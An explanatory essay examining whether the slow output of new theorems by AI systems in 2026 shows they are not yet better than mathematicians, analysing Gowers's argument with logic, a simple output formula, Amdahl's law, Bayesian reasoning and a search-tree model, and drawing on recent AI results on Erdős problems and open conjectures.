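# Does a slow output of new theorems show that AI is not yet better than mathematicians?

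## Where the argument comes from and what it claims

The throughput argument is that artificial intelligence (AI) is not yet better than people at mathematics, because AI systems work much faster than people and would produce far more new mathematics than they do if they were also better at it. It comes from Timothy Gowers's blog post *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, published on 12 August 2026. Gowers is a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in 1998. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

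The argument takes up two sentences of the post, and the conclusion comes first. LLMs do not yet seem to be "better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics", because if they were, given their speed, "there would be much more of a flood of results". Set out in logical order, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems do mathematics much faster than people.
2. If they were also better than every human at every part of mathematics, their speed would lead to a flood of new results.
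3. There is no such flood.
4. So AI systems are not yet better than every human at every part of mathematics.

Gowers conveys the third premise only through the words "much more". He had just called the latest AI results "extraordinarily impressive", so he accepted that results were arriving but denied that they were arriving at the rate one would expect from systems both faster and better than people. A flood must therefore mean a rate of new results far above what human mathematicians produce. He does not say how far above, which matters because ten times the human rate would be a very different test from a thousand times.

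Gowers told readers in "the distant future (a month from now, say)" that he was describing early August 2026, and that he fully expected LLMs' abilities to keep changing rapidly. He did not claim that they would never do some particular thing. The two sentences mainly introduced another question, which kinds of problem suit LLMs, and most of the post concerns how people and machines search for proofs. Some readers missed this. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticized another outlet for reducing the post to the verdict that LLMs calculate well and think poorly.

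### Open problems, proofs and checking

An open problem is a mathematical question with no known answer. Mathematicians pose many more questions than they can settle, and some keep lists of them. The best known list in recent AI work is of problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left thousands of questions in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. The site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones when Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* appeared. A problem marked open on such a list may already have a published answer that nobody has pointed out yet. At Christmas 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated solution to Problem 333, and a few hours later another user found that Erdős had published a solution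 himself in 1977.

A proof is a chain of logical steps that establishes a statement in every case it covers. A counterexample is an object that shows a general statement to be false. For example, the number 2 is a counterexample to the claim that all prime numbers are odd. In research, the object may be enormously complicated, and showing that it has the required properties may take a long proof, so a counterexample is not always easier to find or check than a proof.

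A mathematician who believes she has settled a problem usually writes out the argument, posts it online and sends it to a journal, where specialists read it for errors. Other mathematicians rely on it once enough competent people have read it without finding a gap. This reading is slow, so many AI results now come with a second check, in a language called Lean. A person or an AI system rewrites the statement and every step of the proof in Lean, and a computer then verifies that each step follows from earlier ones. An author can mark a missing step with the word "sorry", so a finished proof doesn't contain that word. The computer cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the one in the press release. Zvi Mowshowitz made this point about the August results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, but added that they looked good so far.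 Somebody still has to read the statement, which is much less work than reading the proof.

### The results Gowers had in view

Three announcements lay behind the post. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI released a counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. In the nine-point example from Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, a straight line yields eight such pairs and a three-by-three grid yields twelve. In 1946 Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better, and he conjectured that nothing could beat it. Most experts agreed with him for eighty years. An unreleased OpenAI model built a highly symmetrical grid in a higher-dimensional space and flattened it onto the plane, which gave more pairs than Erdős had thought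 possible. Before the announcement, OpenAI asked a group of mathematicians, including Gowers, to check the proof. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

The Jacobian conjecture, which was disproved in July, concerns polynomial maps, which take in *n* complex numbers and return *n* polynomials in those numbers. Each such map *F* has a Jacobian determinant, det *DF*, which measures how the map stretches space near each point. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map has a local inverse. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, states the conjecture as the claim that if det *DF* is a non-zero constant, then *F* has a polynomial inverse that works everywhere. On 20 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a map in three variables that he had found with Claude Fable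 5, a model from the company Anthropic. Its determinant is constant, but it sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Li Jia of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported the same day that several people had confirmed the constant determinant and the three points by direct computation. The whole difficulty was in finding the map. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) describes the search as a mixture of learned intuition and heavy computation.

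Then on 1 August OpenAI published ten results at once, all from an internal version of a model named Astra. The 249-page collection of manuscripts came with a Lean proof of each result, none containing "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the ten as a selection from problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The model generated the arguments and the Lean versions, and people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts.

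| Subject | The question in plain terms | What Astra's result gives |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing | How densely can equal balls fill a space of many dimensions? | New upper limits on the density |
| Binary and spherical codes | How many strings of 0s and 1s can one choose if any two must differ in many places? | Exponentially better bounds, with similar ones for points on a sphere |
| Non-sofic groups | Can finite shufflings approximate every group (a system of operations that one can combine and undo)? | A group for which they cannot |
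| Connes's rigidity conjecture | Does a certain algebra built from a group always determine the group, for groups of a particular kind? | A disproof |
| Arithmetic circuits | How many additions and multiplications does it take to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant? | New lower limits, of order *n*⁴/log *n* for formulas |
| Quantum parallel repetition | How fast do two players' chances fall if they must win many copies of a quantum game at once? | Exponentially fast, for two-player games in general |
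| Closest vector problem | How hard is it to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point? | Hard even to approximate within a polynomial factor |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | How large can a convex body be if its centre of mass is the only grid point inside it? | The maximum, in every dimension |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | If one colours every link between points with one of *k* colours, how many points force a one-coloured triangle? | A number that grows faster than exponentially in *k* |
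| Extremal graph theory | How many links can a network have while avoiding given patterns? | Answers to Erdős problems 146 and 180 |

Gowers refers to these as ten solved problems, which is slightly generous. A better limit on the density of packed balls, for example, leaves the exact density unknown. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself described the problems as ones that had been resolved or on which "substantial progress" had been made. This hardly diminishes the list. Gowers thought the non-sofic group answered one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory, and he had not necessarily expected to see the Ramsey question settled in his lifetime. He also observed that nearly all of the most famous successes of LLMs had been counterexamples or constructions of examples, but that LLMs could prove difficult general statements too. Several rows of the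 table are general theorems, which supports his last point.

### Better at some things, at most things, at everything

People who argue about whether AI is "better than mathematicians" often disagree about whether that means better at some parts of mathematics, most parts, or every part. They can easily treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence about another.

By the summer of 2026, it was hard to dispute that AI was better at some parts of mathematics. In May, Gowers had judged a result that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found in under two hours to be worth "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD" (quoted in Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*, 2026). Few doctoral students work that fast. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and is one of the most active contributors to Bloom's website, told Quanta Magazine that LLMs were clearly better at mathematics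 than he was. But he added that the proofs he eventually writes are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's. His comparison therefore favours LLMs at finding proofs but not at explaining them.

Whether AI was better at most parts is harder to judge, partly because there is no agreed list of them. Mathematicians who use the systems say the help is very uneven. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter describes "sharp peaks and valleys" in performance, where he had expected a steady decline as problems got harder. Pixton (2026) writes in *Large Language Models in Math* that he uses LLMs fairly often in his research but expects their value to vary greatly between mathematicians and between types of problem.

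Gowers rejects the strongest claim, that AI is better than every human at every part of mathematics, or "better across the field" for short. That claim is false if even one specialist is still ahead of AI in one activity. Gowers's conclusion is therefore weak, and would be true even if AI outperformed all but a few hundred people at nearly everything in mathematics.

The lack of a flood of new theorems is not strong evidence against the weaker claims either. Suppose AI were better than everyone at nine tenths of mathematical work but worse at the remaining tenth, say at judging which line of attack deserves another month, and that most important results needed some of that tenth. The weak part would then limit how fast new results arrived, and there would be no flood even though AI was better at most of mathematics. Anyone who cites the throughput argument to show that AI is a poor or even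 average mathematician is drawing a stronger conclusion than Gowers did.

### Patel's question

This kind of reasoning predates the results of 2026. In August 2023, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised almost all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person with such a memory would notice that two symptoms had related causes and find a cure. The question became well known in 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution, that Patel reported having heard no good answers. In April of that year, Patel put the question to the writer Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

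Patel and Gowers both start with an advantage that machines plainly have, memory for Patel and speed for Gowers. They ask what a very able mind would do with it, and observe that this has not happened. A bigger difference between them is what would make their arguments out of date. Patel's puzzle depends on there being no discoveries at all, so one clear discovery is enough to resolve it. Gowers's argument is about the rate of discovery, so only a very large number of discoveries in a short time would undermine it, and he could still make it within days of ten major results.

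The replies to Patel already contain much of the later disagreement. Amodei thought the models were not quite skilled enough, which is the conclusion Gowers would later reach about mathematics. Alexander doubted that people do any better. He noted that English speakers know "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" all their lives without noticing that the words share a root, and that searching every possible connection soon becomes unmanageable without good instincts about where to look. Kokotajlo suspected that hardly anyone had seriously tried to make models look for such connections, and pointed out that their training had not rewarded it. If he was right, the missing discoveries were weak evidence about what the models could do. Patel answered that he thought Google DeepMind had tried.

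By the time METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* looked back at Patel's question on 14 August 2026, people using AI had that year settled the Jacobian conjecture, as well as one problem and half of another from the mathematician Ben Green's list of a hundred. Much more followed in the autumn. The first result, described in Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, was announced on 8 September. An OpenAI system was said to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

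## The logic of inferring ability from output

The throughput argument is a modus tollens: if P, then Q; not Q; so not P. Here P is the statement that AI is both faster than people and better across the field, and Q is the statement that a flood of new results is arriving. The form is valid, so nobody can consistently accept the premises and reject the conclusion. If there is no flood, P is false, and since AI is clearly faster, it must not be better across the field.

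Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise. In early August 2026 hardly anybody thought that results were arriving at many times the human rate, so the premise to examine is "if P, then Q". A system can be fast and brilliant and still produce nothing that the public ever sees, for instance because nobody runs it. Gowers needs the premise to hold in the world as it was that summer, and it holds only if five further things were true:

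1. People were running the systems on a large number of open problems, with enough computing time for each.
2. A good share of those problems were within reach. Being better than every human is no guarantee of this, since a problem can be too hard for the best human and also for something better.
3. The speed advantage applied to the whole work of solving a problem, including the failed approaches, and not only to writing down steps.
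4. People were checking the results and publishing them within the period observed.
5. Somebody was counting, or would at least have noticed a jump.

### Which premise to blame

With the hidden premises included, the argument is that if P and all five of them are true, there will be a flood of new theorems. There is no flood, so at least one of these six statements is false. The argument is still valid, but its conclusion is weaker, because the false statement need not be P, the claim about ability.

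The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about physics early in the twentieth century. He argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction from it takes many other beliefs, such as beliefs about how the instruments work. A failed prediction shows that something in the group is wrong but not what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. Astronomers kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and the calculations of Adams and Leverrier led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit did not fit either, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. But Vulcan does not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory. Astronomers could explain Mercury's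 orbit only after Einstein developed general relativity.

Someone could have held in August 2026 that AI was already better than mathematicians across the field, and that output was slow because too few people were running it. That explanation might have been true or false, like the unseen planets astronomers once proposed to explain irregularities in known orbits. They found Neptune, but Vulcan turned out not to exist. Neptune was a respectable proposal because astronomers knew where to look for it with a telescope. The hidden premises in judging AI's ability from its output can be checked too, since people can count attempts and time how long a finished proof takes to appear.

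Much the same premises have been offered in answer to a different question, which counts against the suspicion that they are excuses invented to protect a high opinion of AI from any possible evidence. Two days after the blog post, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a similar list of possible reasons why AI had sped up some kinds of discovery more than others. The list included how much people spend on running the models, how hard the work is for LLMs, how much of the progress stays confidential, and how good the data are.

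### Output as a product of four numbers

Most of the hidden premises fit into one formula. Let *V* be the number of visible results in a month, meaning results that people have found, checked and made public by the end of it. Then, on average,

*V* = *A* × *r* × *s* × *c*

where

- *A* is the number of attempts, each of them a run of an AI system on a different open problem;
- *r* is the share of those problems that are within reach, so that the system can solve them with a realistic budget;
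- *s* is the chance that an attempt on a problem within reach succeeds;
- *c* is the share of successes that people check and publish in time.

The formula holds by definition, whatever the four values are. Its use is to separate what a bare count of theorems runs together.

Suppose a company makes 100 attempts in a month, a fifth of the problems are within reach, half the attempts on those succeed, and half the successes appear in time. (The numbers here and in the worked examples below are illustrative.) Then *V* = 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5. If the company runs the same system on 4,000 problems of the same kind, *V* rises to 200. The system's ability has not changed, so *r* and *s* stay the same, but an observer who judged ability by output would think the system had become forty times better.

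Ability affects the formula mainly through *r* and *s*, and neither can be greater than 1. A system that solves every problem it is given would therefore produce only 100 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 50 visible results from 100 attempts, a quarter of what the mediocre system produces from 4,000. A faster system would allow a company to make more attempts, but how many it makes depends on its budget and on what else it wants to do with its computers.

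Very different systems can also produce the same output:

| Situation | *A* | *r* | *s* | *c* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling system, moderate use | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Perfect system, hardly used | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Perfect system, most results unpublished | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Weak system, very heavy use | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a shopping example with the same structure. If you spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, I know you did not buy six oranges, but I cannot tell whether you bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Similarly, five visible results in a month rule out some possibilities, such as a total of three attempts, but leave many others open.

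An observer who also knew *A* and *c* could divide *V* by both to get the solve rate, *r* × *s* (problems solved divided by problems attempted). It is 0.1 for the middling system and 1 for both perfect ones. The solve rate is a much better measure of ability than *V*, though it still depends on how hard the chosen problems were, and nobody outside a company can calculate it unless the company reports its failures. OpenAI called its ten August results a selection, which does not show how many other problems the model had solved or how many it had tried without success.

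The formula also gives the number of attempts needed for a large output of theorems. As an example of an extreme view, METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August 2026 that AI would soon be proving more than a thousand conjectures a month. At the worked example's rate of one visible result per twenty attempts, a thousand results a month would require 20,000 attempts, each on a different open problem.

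A high solve rate can occur without a clear acceleration in overall progress, as a case from outside pure mathematics shows. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new best results on all five optimisation problems they had tried, using a simple model and very little computing. Yet METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running measures of progress in algorithms, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and called this "somewhat of a puzzle". A high solve rate combined with few attempts would explain it. So would a choice of five unusually easy problems, or companies keeping their improvements to themselves. METR does not decide between such explanations.

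In practice the four numbers also affect one another. A company that moves from 100 problems to 4,000 has probably tried the most promising ones already, so *r* falls. The share of solutions that get published, *c*, may fall more. In the example, 4,000 attempts yield 400 solutions, but if the available experts can check only 20 of them a month, *c* drops from 0.5 to 0.05, and *V* is 20 instead of 200.

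### How one slow step limits the total

Computer scientists have a formula for this kind of limit. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as that part takes up the time. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law.

If a group of mathematicians spends 60 hours finding a typical proof and 40 hours writing it up and checking it, an AI system that finds proofs a thousand times faster would cut the first step to under four minutes. The whole job would still take just over 40 hours, down from 100, so the group could produce about two and a half times as many theorems. A millionfold speedup would leave that figure almost unchanged. Further large gains would have to come from faster writing and checking. If the group cut that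 work to 4 hours as well, its output would rise to nearly 25 times the original.

This kind of limit weakens the throughput argument more than a shortfall that only divides the output. If AI could in principle produce results at 1,000 times the human rate, and only one in twenty became visible, there would still be 50 times as many visible results as people produce. A large enough speed advantage can therefore make up for a good deal of idleness and secrecy, which is the best reason to take the inference seriously even though its hidden premises are shaky. But a speed advantage cannot make up for a fixed limit, because if people can check only so many proofs a month, any extra proofs have to wait.

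Gowers could answer that checking proofs and writing them up are part of mathematics, so an AI that was better and faster at everything would do the slow 40 hours as well, and there would be no queue of unchecked proofs. On this view, the queue is a sign that AI is not yet better across the field. This answer works only to the extent that checking and writing up are slow because machines do them badly. If journals and readers insist that a person understand a proof before they rely on it, the process will stay slow however good the machines are. Lean shortens the process but does not remove it, since a person still has to read the formal statement.

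### How much a missing flood should change one's mind

The natural claim is that better and faster AI would very probably, not certainly, produce many new theorems quickly, and modus tollens does not work for claims of that kind. Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, shows this with a pack of cards. If the pack is normal and the draw is random, the chance of drawing the seven of hearts is only 1 in 52. But drawing it does not show that the pack is probably not normal, because every card was equally improbable and one of them had to come up.

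Sober, a philosopher of science, argues that an observation can be improbable under a hypothesis without counting against it. He uses an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A valet fetches one of two urns. In one of them 2% of the balls are white, and in the other 0.0001% are. You draw a ball and it is white. This was unlikely if the valet brought the 2% urn, but 20,000 times less likely if he brought the other, so the white ball is evidence for the 2% urn. Sober concludes that, unless a hypothesis strictly rules an observation out, the observation can only be evidence for one hypothesis over another, and it favours the one that makes it more probable. The throughput argument therefore depends on how likely the absence of a flood of new theorems would be if AI were better across the field, compared with how likely it would be if AI were not.

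Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a number. It needs three inputs:

- how probable one thought it, before looking at the output, that AI was better across the field (the prior), say 0.3;
- the probability of seeing no flood if AI is not better, say 0.95;
- the probability of seeing no flood if AI is better, say 0.1.

Imagine 1,000 possible situations that match these numbers. AI is better in 300 of them, and in a tenth of those, 30, there is no flood. AI is not better in the other 700, and in 95% of those, 665, there is no flood. An observer who sees no flood must be in one of the 30 + 665 = 695 situations without one. AI is better in 30 of the 695, so the probability that it is better is now 30/695, or about 0.04. In symbols, where the bar means "given that",

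P(better | no flood) = P(no flood | better) × P(better) / P(no flood)

The missing flood has cut the probability from 0.3 to 0.04, which is strong evidence by any standard.

Nearly all of this strength comes from the figure of 0.1, the chance that no flood would appear if AI were better. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence holds only when one would probably have seen nothing either way. In a standard example, diggers look for a fossil of an intermediate form between two species. Suppose they have barely begun, and would have found one only one time in a thousand if the species share an ancestor. Their failure to find one is then almost as likely if the species share an ancestor (0.999) as if they do not (1), so it is almost no evidence against a shared ancestor. If they had searched so thoroughly that they would have found one nine times in ten, the same failure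 would be serious evidence against it.

The figure of 0.1 depends on the hidden premises all being true. Suppose instead that they all hold with probability 0.6, and that there is no flood if any of them fails. Five independent premises that are each 90% likely are all true only 59% of the time, so 0.6 is not a pessimistic estimate. If AI is better, the chance of a flood is now 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the chance of no flood is 0.46. AI is better in 300 of the 1,000 situations, and 138 of those now have no flood. The probability that AI is better, given no flood, is now 138/(138 + 665), or about 0.17.

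So the slow output of new theorems is still evidence that AI is not better, but much weaker evidence. It is now only about twice as likely if AI is not better as if it is, down from 9.5 times. If the hidden premises hold just 20% of the time, the probability that AI is better falls only from 0.3 to 0.27.

In the same calculation, a hidden premise has failed in 120 of the 138 situations where AI is better and there is no flood. Anyone still convinced that AI was better across the field should therefore be fairly confident that something else went wrong, and should be able to say what. But these figures depend on the probabilities one puts in, so people who disagree about those will divide the blame differently. A reader who began with a probability of 0.8 that AI is better, instead of 0.3, would end at 0.66 and still think AI probably better. Philosophers disagree about how much this kind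 of calculation achieves. Strevens argues in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that the standard Bayesian way of dividing blame between a theory and its background assumptions begs the question against those who think the problem has no solution, and he offers a different Bayesian solution.

### Why a flood would not prove the reverse

Even if the lack of a flood of new theorems shows that AI is not yet better than mathematicians, a flood would not show that it is better. "If P, then Q" allows Q to come about in other ways. By the formula for *V*, a company that runs a middling system on 4,000 problems instead of 100 gets forty times the output with no gain in ability.

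Computer security saw a large rise in output before mathematics did. cURL is a program that many other programs use to transfer data over the internet. METR counted 9 reported security flaws in it for all of 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026, of which 15 showed some sign that AI had helped find them. Twelve of those 15 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Databases of flaws that attackers had exploited grew much more slowly than databases of all known flaws. Output did rise, but the increase leaned towards minor discoveries, and it did not show that AI was better than every specialist at every part of security work.

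Output in mathematics may also lean towards whatever AI does best. After the results of the autumn, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, called AI systems "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". This is a very strong claim, but it covers only one activity. Mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking and build theories that make a whole subject clearer, and a count of solved problems barely measures either. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls theorems, proofs and refutations the "countable part of mathematics", a residue of work whose real product is human understanding. Many mathematicians would find "residue" too dismissive a word for a proof. But one can disagree with him about what mathematics is for and still accept that understanding and explaining are parts of it, so a large output of theorems would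 not show that AI is better than mathematicians at everything.

Gowers said he would look for a particular kind of proof as a sign of wider ability, one whose method is new and surprising, hard to stumble on by accident, and natural in hindsight. He did not propose counting proofs, and one proof of this kind would impress him in a way that many routine ones might not. His model was the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. The method was unlike anything he had thought of trying, and other mathematicians quickly found further uses for it.

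A flood would still be some evidence that AI was better across the field. How strong that evidence is depends on the chance of a flood if AI is not better, which the calculation above implicitly set at 0.05 by putting the chance of no flood at 0.95. With that figure, and assuming the hidden premises hold, a flood would raise the probability that AI is better from 0.3 to 0.89. But 0.05 is far too low if a system with a few great strengths and some serious weaknesses could cause a flood just by running on enough problems. If the chance is 0.5 instead, a flood raises the probability only to 0.44, while a missing flood still lowers it to 0.08. A missing flood can therefore be strong evidence against superiority even if a flood would be weak evidence for it, but only given real confidence in the hidden premises. If they hold 60% of the time, and the chance of a flood without superiority is still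 0.5, a missing flood lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.28 and a flood raises it to 0.32.

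## What speed buys in a search for proofs

The speed advantage looks largest in a single successful run. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) reports that the model produced PhD-level research in about an hour, with no important mathematical input from him. This is the May result that he compared to a thesis chapter. It improved on work by a mathematician named Rajagopal, who thought the first part of the improvement was routine but admired the idea behind the rest. The Decoder's *Fields medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered PhD-level math research* quotes Rajagopal as saying that he would have been very proud to find that idea after a week or two of pondering. ChatGPT found and proved it in less than an hour. If a week of pondering means 40 hours, the model was at least 40 to 80 times faster.

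That is the time for one successful attempt. The rate of new theorems depends on the time per solved problem, including failed attempts, and on how many copies of a system run at once, which is mostly a matter of cost. The best data on these come from *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website. Bloom picked 68 open conjectures from the site for their interest and difficulty, and they gave each of five models one attempt at each conjecture. An attempt ended after $300 or 72 hours and counted as a success only if the model produced a Lean proof or disproof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

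| Measure | GPT-6 Astra on the 68 conjectures |
|---|---|
| Time for a successful attempt | 15 and 16 hours |
| Machine time per solved problem, with failures | about 675 hours |
| Calendar time if all 68 attempts run at once | about 20 hours |
| Cost per solved problem, with failures | about $10,000 |

The second and third rows are estimates. The two successful runs cost about $15 an hour, so $300 would cover about 20 hours at that rate. A person working 40 hours a week would take about 17 weeks to work 675 hours. This is still fast for problems whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal, but the advantage is much smaller than the hour in May suggests. Most of the speed at this level comes from running many copies at the same time.

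AI also speeds up only part of a mathematician's work. The blogger dynomight (2026) estimates in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* that AI raises their own productivity at mathematics by about 50%, even though it often does in minutes what used to take hours. Thinking up theorems, writing and reorganising still take time, and AI is still bad at some of them. By Amdahl's law, if AI had made some tasks instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, a 50% gain would mean that those tasks had once taken up a third of the working day.

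### What the August results cost

OpenAI put the cost of its ten August results at roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 a result. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog the same day that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 "on each one", but OpenAI's own page gives the figure as the cost of all the tokens needed to solve "these problems". (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and companies charge by the token.) Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, also wrote that all ten "combined" had cost under $2,000, in a post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More math breakthroughs from GPT models* (2026).

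OpenAI calculated the cost per result at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra's own prices turned out to be about twice as high, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, which makes the cost about $400 a result. Rybin's *Understanding LLM math capabilities via search* gives a similar, independent estimate for the unit-distance counterexample, between $100 and $540 depending on the price per token. That estimate relies on a guess that the full reasoning was 20 times as long as the 120 pages of summarised reasoning OpenAI had released.

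The $2,000 does not include writing the manuscripts or translating the proofs into Lean, which came afterwards. The translation can be the larger job. The unit-distance proof fills 18 pages, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the Lean version at 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

The figure also leaves out problems that Astra failed to solve. In remarks quoted by Zvi, Brown said that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success, though without spending much on each. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out that OpenAI has not disclosed how many it tried or what they cost. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, the two successful runs cost $218 and $247, similar to the cost of OpenAI's results, but including the 66 failures raised the cost per solution about fortyfold.

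Even $10,000 is cheap for a solution to an important open problem, but the price rises as the easier problems run out. If it stayed at $10,000, a thousand solutions would cost $10 million, which a large AI company could easily afford, and cost would then be a poor explanation for the slow output of new theorems.

### What more computing buys

Adamczewski and Bloom also ran Astra on the same conjectures again, often with larger budgets. Total spending came to over $220,000, about eleven times the cost of the original test, and the number of solved conjectures rose from two to five. The extra three therefore cost an average of at least $65,000 each. One of them was Problem 1, a question about sets of whole numbers that dates from 1931. Astra had already disproved that conjecture in the original test, but the $405 cost was over the limit.

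| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Another 56 conjectures were each attempted two to five times, and all 172 attempts failed. The average chance of success was therefore probably below 2% per attempt.

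Repeated attempts help most with problems like 548 and 571. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, three independent attempts have about a 70% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are unnecessary on Problem 74, and they achieved nothing on most of the list. A faster or cheaper system could make many more attempts and still leave most of these conjectures open.

Budgets and set-ups varied across these extra runs, so they were not a controlled study of how success grows with computing. Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic one. The requirement for a Lean proof may also have excluded some correct arguments. Still, two and a half times the solutions is a poor return on eleven times the money, and Gowers's account of how LLMs search for proofs offers a reason for it.

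### The search tree

Gowers pictures the search for a proof as a tree. The problem is at the root, each fork is a choice of what to try next, and a proof is a path from the root to a leaf where the problem is solved. Most paths lead nowhere. One can search more of the tree by working faster, or reduce the search by pruning, which means dropping unpromising branches early.

Gowers is confident that LLMs know a great deal of mathematics, so they will probably find a fairly standard argument if one exists, and that they are fast enough to try many ideas that fail. He therefore guesses that they do best on problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, not necessarily very new ones, until one works. He expects people to be better, for now, at finding surprising arguments that come from thinking more and more deeply about a problem.

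One way to find an example is to test a conjecture on standard objects, one after another, which requires knowledge and patience. Another is successive approximation, in which a mathematician writes down a guess that will probably fail, works out what went wrong, and makes a better guess. But this works only for someone who can tell whether the guesses are getting closer.

A simple calculation shows how much pruning is worth. Suppose there are *b* live options at every step, meaning options that the searcher has not ruled out. There are then *b*^*d* possible paths of *d* steps, and someone who can examine *N* positions at the ends of such paths can search to a depth of

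*d* = log *N* / log *b*

A mathematician who can examine a million positions and considers only two options per step can search to depth 20, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A machine a million times faster can examine 10¹² positions in the same time, but if it tries ten options per step, it reaches only depth 12. To reach depth 20, it would have to be another hundred million times faster.

The same assumptions give the number of problems that each could search completely in that time:

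| Steps in the proof | Problems the person can search | Problems the machine can search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62,500 | 100,000,000 |
| 8 | 3,906 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 244 | 1 |
| 16 | 15 | 0 |
| 20 | about 1 | 0 |

The machine is far ahead on short proofs, and the person overtakes it at nine steps. Speed without pruning produces many shallow results and few deep ones. These numbers are invented. No mathematician examines a million positions, and the options at a real step are hard to count. But as long as the number of paths multiplies at each step, a faster search gets only slightly deeper. With ten options per step, an elevenfold increase in spending, like the one in Adamczewski and Bloom's further attempts, allows about one more step.

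Better pruning would help much more than extra speed. If the machine could cut its live options from ten to four, it would reach a depth of almost 20 at the same speed. With two options, like the mathematician, it would reach almost 40. A machine that was faster than people and as good at pruning would therefore find very deep proofs as well as many shallow ones. According to the throughput argument, this is roughly what an AI that is better across the field would do.

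Knowledge also helps by shortening the proof. Anyone who knows a theorem can cite it in one step instead of proving it. If known theorems can replace two five-step stretches of a 20-step proof, only 12 steps remain, and the machine can find them. The 18-page unit-distance proof used a deep theorem in this way. Broad knowledge can therefore make up for weak pruning, but only where the right theorems already exist.

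A tree that grows this fast would also explain why a model can solve almost all of one set of hard problems and almost none of another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of an earlier Epoch AI benchmark, whose problems have known answers. The same model scored 3% on Bloom's open problems. If each extra step makes the search ten times larger, a model that almost always succeeds at one proof length can almost always fail when proofs are a few steps longer. The tests also differ in other ways, since only the second required proofs in Lean.

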